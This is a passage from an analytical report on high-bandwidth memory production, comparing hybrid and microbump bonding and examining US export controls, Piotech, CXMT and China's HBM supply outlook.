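Samsung has been more eager: it publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025, but then used thermocompression bonding. In March 2026, DIGITIMES still expected partial use in 16-layer HBM4E at the earliest. By July, TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) reported that volume production might slip to 2029 or 2030, to coincide with NVIDIA's Feynman processors. This is consistent with *세메스 "HBM5 이후 하이브리드 본딩 툴 본격 사용"* (권, 2026), in which the research head at SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, expects hybrid bonders to come into serious use after HBM5. *SK Hynix HBM Faces Bonding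 Setback Amid Micron Strike* (Hart, 2026) cites an unconfirmed October report that Samsung was sending hybrid-bonded samples to customers. Even if true, this would be compatible with volume production in 2029.

Micron has disclosed less. *HBM der Zukunft* (Rißka, 2026) reports that Micron's Hot Chips talk included almost nothing about HBM4E or HBM5. TrendForce reported in 2024 that all three companies had settled on hybrid bonding for 20-layer HBM5, but JEDEC's discussion of taller stacks has since weakened the reason for that choice.

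A manufacturer can therefore make every generation of HBM now in mass production without a hybrid bonder. It does need equipment for TSVs, wafer thinning and microbump bonding. Piotech's sale of a wafer bonder to a flash maker is evidence of flash production but not of HBM output.

### Could a latecomer start with hybrid bonding?

A new Chinese HBM maker might have reasons to skip microbumps. It has fewer old machines to write off, and Chinese engineers have years of bonding experience from Xtacking. It could also worry less about price, since export controls limit its customers' access to foreign HBM. According to TrendForce's 2024 analysis, reprinted by I-Connect007, a maker that adopts hybrid bonding early could also learn the process before later generations require it.

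Samsung's experience counts against the idea that a newcomer to HBM could start with hybrid bonding. Samsung trailed SK hynix in HBM and had good reason to try to leap ahead. Despite decades of DRAM experience and its own equipment subsidiary, it went back to thermocompression bonding for HBM4. A newcomer would have to master TSVs, thin dies and stacking while also learning a bonding method that the leaders have not yet brought into volume production. Experience with Xtacking would help with polishing and surface preparation, but much less with placing single dies and getting a dozen joints right in every stack.

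A latecomer that can sell expensive memory despite poor yields might still try hybrid bonding from the start. It seems more likely to begin with microbumps and use hybrid bonding later, perhaps starting with bonded pairs.

### Other kinds of stacked DRAM

Wafer bonding may suit future 3D DRAM better than it suits HBM. Memory makers plan to stand each cell's transistor upright or, later, to build many layers of cells on one wafer, as in 3D NAND. They could then put the control circuits on a second wafer and bond the two face to face. Like Xtacking, this needs one bond between dies of equal size. If 3D DRAM reaches production in this form, the wafer bonders now used for flash could also be used for DRAM, and manufacturers could stack the resulting dies into HBM.

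Another approach is to bond DRAM directly to a processor, which shortens the path data travels. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer, plans to ship such DRAM in 2027 for AI in devices outside data centres. For larger processors, Samsung is developing zHBM, which would place the DRAM on top of the processor instead of beside it. Samsung estimates that zHBM would use about 70% less DRAM power than HBM5, according to *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (Financial News, 2026). This is a projection for a product that does not yet exist, and the DRAM would be directly exposed to the processor's heat.

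Chinese researchers have claimed that a 14-nanometre processor joined to Chinese DRAM by hybrid bonding could rival much newer foreign chips. Unlike HBM, such a product would need hybrid bonding from the start. According to Tom's Hardware, no foundry in China has shown that it can mass-produce one.

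## China's HBM production under US export controls

The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024, so Chinese designers of AI processors need a domestic supply. The same rules restrict tools for some steps of HBM production, though their equipment lists don't name hybrid bonding machines. China's main shortage seems to be good DRAM dies and the means to turn them into reliable stacks.

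### The limit on HBM

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set the HBM limit in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers HBM whose "memory bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A limit on bandwidth alone would have let buyers switch to a larger number of smaller stacks.

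The table applies the limit to four generations of HBM, with an assumed area of 110 square millimetres for every stack. That is roughly the size of an HBM3 stack. HBM2 stacks are somewhat smaller and HBM4 stacks larger.

| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density at 110 mm² (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 2.3 | 128 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 4.2 | 230 |
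| HBM3 | 819 | 7.4 | 410 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 18.6 | 1,024 |

The exact area matters little for HBM3, because a stack would have to be nearly four times as large to avoid exceeding the limit. The bureau wrote that all HBM then in production exceeded it.

The rule also applies to HBM made abroad with US technology or tools, so in practice it covers the Korean makers. The bureau presumes that it will refuse licences for sales to buyers headquartered in China and approve them for sales to foreign companies operating there.

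The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) allows some sales without a licence, but only if the memory's bandwidth is below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. In the table, only HBM2 qualifies. The seller must be from the US or an allied country and ship directly to the site that will package the memory with another chip. If a Chinese company owns the site, the finished chips must go back to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the seller must stop further shipments until it can explain the difference, and must report the difference if it finds no explanation within 60 days. The finished product must also stay below the US performance thresholds for AI processors.

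If HBM is already packaged with a processor and the product's main function is processing, the controls on processors apply instead of the HBM limit. Their main threshold corresponds to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. NVIDIA designed its H20 processor, which carries 96 gigabytes of HBM3, to stay below these thresholds, but the US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025. In January 2026 the government moved to case-by-case review for processors as powerful as NVIDIA's H200, which carries 141 gigabytes.

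SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained packages in which HBM was weakly soldered to cheap logic chips, so that they could remove the memory and reuse it.

### Controls on the tools

The bureau also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which had depended on the size of the smallest features. Under that definition, a factory could make denser memory by stacking dies without falling under the controls. The new definition counted DRAM as advanced if a memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square microns or a stack held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A stack of eight 16-gigabit dies holds about 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre, four times the limit.

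Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended the rules again. It raised the cell-size limit to 0.0026 square microns, lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, and extended the rules to any DRAM die with more than 3,000 TSVs. An HBM4 die has over 20,000, so the rules cover it.

This affects tool supply because a factory that makes advanced chips is subject to end-use controls. Exporters may need a licence to supply it even with equipment that China could otherwise buy freely. The table shows the equipment on the December 2024 lists for each step of HBM production.

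| Step | Equipment on the lists | Control |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers | Etchers for deep capacitor holes less than 40 nanometres wide; machines that deposit the capacitors' insulator | Depends on the buyer and use for most; licence for all of China for the most advanced deposition machines |
| TSVs | Fast, even etchers for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide; etchers that expose the copper from the back | Licence for all of China |
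| Thinning | Machines for processing the backs of wafers thinner than 100 microns | Anti-terrorism only |
| Stacking | Certain die bonders for "hybrid integrated circuits" | Anti-terrorism only |
| Testing | Certain wafer probers; the entry for general chip testers exempts memory testers | Anti-terrorism only |

Anti-terrorism controls alone don't require a licence for exports to China. "Hybrid integrated circuits" is an older term for several components joined in one unit and is unrelated to hybrid bonding.

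The strictest controls therefore fall on the early steps. To make TSVs in volume, a factory needs etchers that cut more than 7 microns a minute and vary in depth by no more than 2% across the wafer, which are the exact thresholds in the rule. China still has suppliers, because the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura both sell TSV etchers. But an etcher that cut less evenly would make the later thinning harder, because some vias would reach deeper into the silicon than others.

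Foreign bonding machines are easier to obtain. The 2024 rule extended US control to many foreign tools that contain even one chip, on the grounds that chip factories everywhere use some US equipment. It exempted most shipments from countries that can impose their own controls, including Austria, Japan and the Netherlands, where EV Group, Tokyo Electron and Besi are based. Their own governments therefore largely decide whether these companies can supply a Chinese memory maker.

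### Piotech on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added Piotech to the Entity List on the same day as the HBM rule. The bureau's presentation *advanced computing sme rule* reports 140 additions to the list and 24 new types of controlled tools. Suppliers now need a licence to send Piotech any item under US jurisdiction, including some foreign-made parts.

Even if Piotech were not listed, another part of the HBM rule could restrict some of the parts it buys. The rule requires a licence for many US-controlled components that a Chinese company will use to develop or produce certain chip-making machines, including those that deposit carbon films denser than 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre. Piotech sells machines for carbon hard masks, the layers that protect a wafer while deep holes are etched into it. If its films are that dense, the rule covers parts for those machines.

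Piotech kept growing fast in 2025, its first full year on the US Entity List, and ended the year with orders worth about 11 billion yuan. It may have relied partly on stockpiled parts, which will run out, and partly on Chinese and other suppliers, which could keep supplying it. Bonders also need precise stages, cameras and sensors, so replacing parts for deposition machines doesn't guarantee that Piotech can do the same for bonders.

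In September 2025 the bureau extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. It suspended this "affiliates rule" in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, initially until 9 November 2026. Piotech owns 53.6% of Piotech Jianke, so the rule would cover the bonding subsidiary even if it were not listed separately. Selling just under 4% of the subsidiary would bring Piotech's stake below 50%, but the bureau could still list the subsidiary by name.

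### Samples, plans and volume production

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in Hefei, is China's largest DRAM maker and the most likely volume supplier of HBM. Press reports in 2024 said it was starting to produce HBM2. Reports in late 2025 said it had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned volume production for 2026. A company needs only some working stacks to send samples, so CXMT's yield can't be judged from them.

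CXMT is also expanding in ordinary memory. In October 2026, DIGITIMES reported that the company aimed to mass-produce DDR5 server modules by the end of the year. These modules could compete with HBM for wafers, though making them would also give CXMT experience in meeting data centres' reliability standards.

The flash maker YMTC entered later. Reuters reported in September 2025 that YMTC was planning to make DRAM, including for HBM, and was developing TSVs. YMTC has been on the Entity List since 2022. Its affiliate XMC, a chip foundry also in Wuhan, had already sought bids in March 2024 for equipment to make HBM, with a planned capacity of at least 3,000 wafers a month. Both companies are experienced in wafer bonding, but these reports describe only plans, and DRAM would be a new business for YMTC.

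Huawei announced its own HBM in September 2025 for two versions of its Ascend 950 processor. The first, planned for early 2026, would have 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The second, planned for the end of 2026, would have 144 gigabytes and 4 terabytes a second. Huawei did not name the manufacturer of the DRAM dies, so the announcement doesn't show that it had found a new source.

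Even at its specified speed, the first processor's entire memory is slower than a single HBM4 stack. If a model had to read all of that memory for every token, the processor could generate about 12 tokens a second for one user. The second processor could generate about 28. That is close to the 30 calculated earlier for a full HBM4 stack, which holds a little less than half as much memory.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls took effect. That is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 of these processors. On those figures, China's output of AI processors would fall sharply once the stockpile ran out, even if its foundries could make far more processor dies.

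Two million stacks is a small number for a company of CXMT's size. Eight-layer stacks would need 16 million good DRAM dies. About 580 dies of 110 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so CXMT would need about 55,000 wafers if half the dies ended up in working stacks. That is roughly a week's output, since it processes more than 200,000 wafers a month. Only some of CXMT's lines can run the newer processes that HBM3 requires, but the total number of wafers is unlikely to be the main limit. If the estimate is right, the limit is probably the yield of suitable dies or the capacity for TSVs and stacking.

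### Piotech's ties to memory makers

Piotech supplies equipment for the early steps of this chain as well as for stacking. Its products include a high-temperature silicon nitride film used mainly as a hard mask in DRAM. It also makes atomic layer deposition machines, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time and can coat the walls of deep holes evenly. It markets some of them for advanced packaging, so depositing the insulating lining of TSVs is a plausible use. Atomic layer deposition machines brought in 301 million yuan in 2025, more than twice as much as hybrid bonding.

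Of Piotech's machines, the Pleione die bonder is the most specific to HBM, but it was still in validation at the end of 2025. Current HBM uses microbumps rather than hybrid bonding, so Piotech's deposition machines could contribute to Chinese HBM sooner than Pleione.

A planned investment may bring Piotech closer to CXMT. In August 2026 Piotech announced that a subsidiary would put up to 500 million yuan into Changzhi Hanhai (长智瀚海), a private fund that invests in chip companies. The full amount would give the subsidiary 9.7% of the enlarged fund, which would total 5.16 billion yuan. The largest investor, with 29.1%, would be the CXMT affiliate Changxin Xinju (长鑫芯聚), which also owns the company managing the fund.

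The name 长鑫芯聚 begins with the same two characters as CXMT's Chinese name, 长鑫存储, and the management company is in Hefei, CXMT's home city. A link is therefore very likely, but Piotech did not identify the investor's owner in its announcement. AMEC, Piotech's shareholder and rival, is also in the fund.

Piotech says the investment will strengthen cooperation along the supply chain. Sharing a fund with a customer's affiliate could help Piotech learn earlier what the customer needs. However, the announced terms contain no commitment to buy machines. The fund has five years to invest and another five to sell its holdings. Piotech's shareholders also had to approve the plan and were due to vote on 7 September.

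### Bonding or DRAM?

The technical argument for denser stacking, the approach of Huawei's Tau scaling law, is strong. Bandwidth depends on the number of connections as well as their speed. An HBM4 stack moves 2,048 gigabytes a second through 2,048 pins, so each pin must carry 8 gigabits a second. With 16,384 connections, each would need to carry only 1 gigabit a second for the same bandwidth. At a pitch of 6 microns, that many copper pads would fit into 0.6 square millimetres.

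Hybrid bonding could let China achieve high bandwidth with slower DRAM and older processors. Chinese factories already have experience using it in flash memory, and Chinese companies make the bonding machines. Bonding DRAM directly to a processor could also let engineers avoid part of the HBM supply chain, including the packaging that connects a memory stack to the processor beside it.

But more connections don't add storage. If a DRAM die of 110 square millimetres holds 2 gigabytes, one layer covering an 800-square-millimetre processor would hold less than 15 gigabytes. Matching the 128 gigabytes of Huawei's first Ascend 950 would take nine layers, which would require TSVs, thin dies and many joints that must all work. The DRAM would also have to read data from its cells fast enough to make full use of the extra connections, while sitting on a hot processor.

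The opposing view is that DRAM quality, yield and stacking capacity are the real limits. If CXMT raised the share of good dies on its wafers from 40% to 80%, it could build twice as many stacks from the same wafers. Raising the success rate of each joint from 97% to 99% would increase the yield of eight-layer stacks from 78% to 92%, which is only 18% more stacks. These percentages are illustrative, and if the joint success rate started at 90%, raising it to 99% would more than double the output. A better bonding machine is therefore most valuable to a manufacturer whose joints often fail.

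For HBM, the second view has better support. SK hynix and Samsung use microbumps and still make faster memory than China does, so the lack of hybrid bonding can't explain why China is behind. The case for hybrid bonding is stronger for processors, where Huawei wants to stack logic on logic and doesn't need a dozen good DRAM dies for every product. Progress in stacking logic could give China faster processors without easing its shortage of the memory they need.
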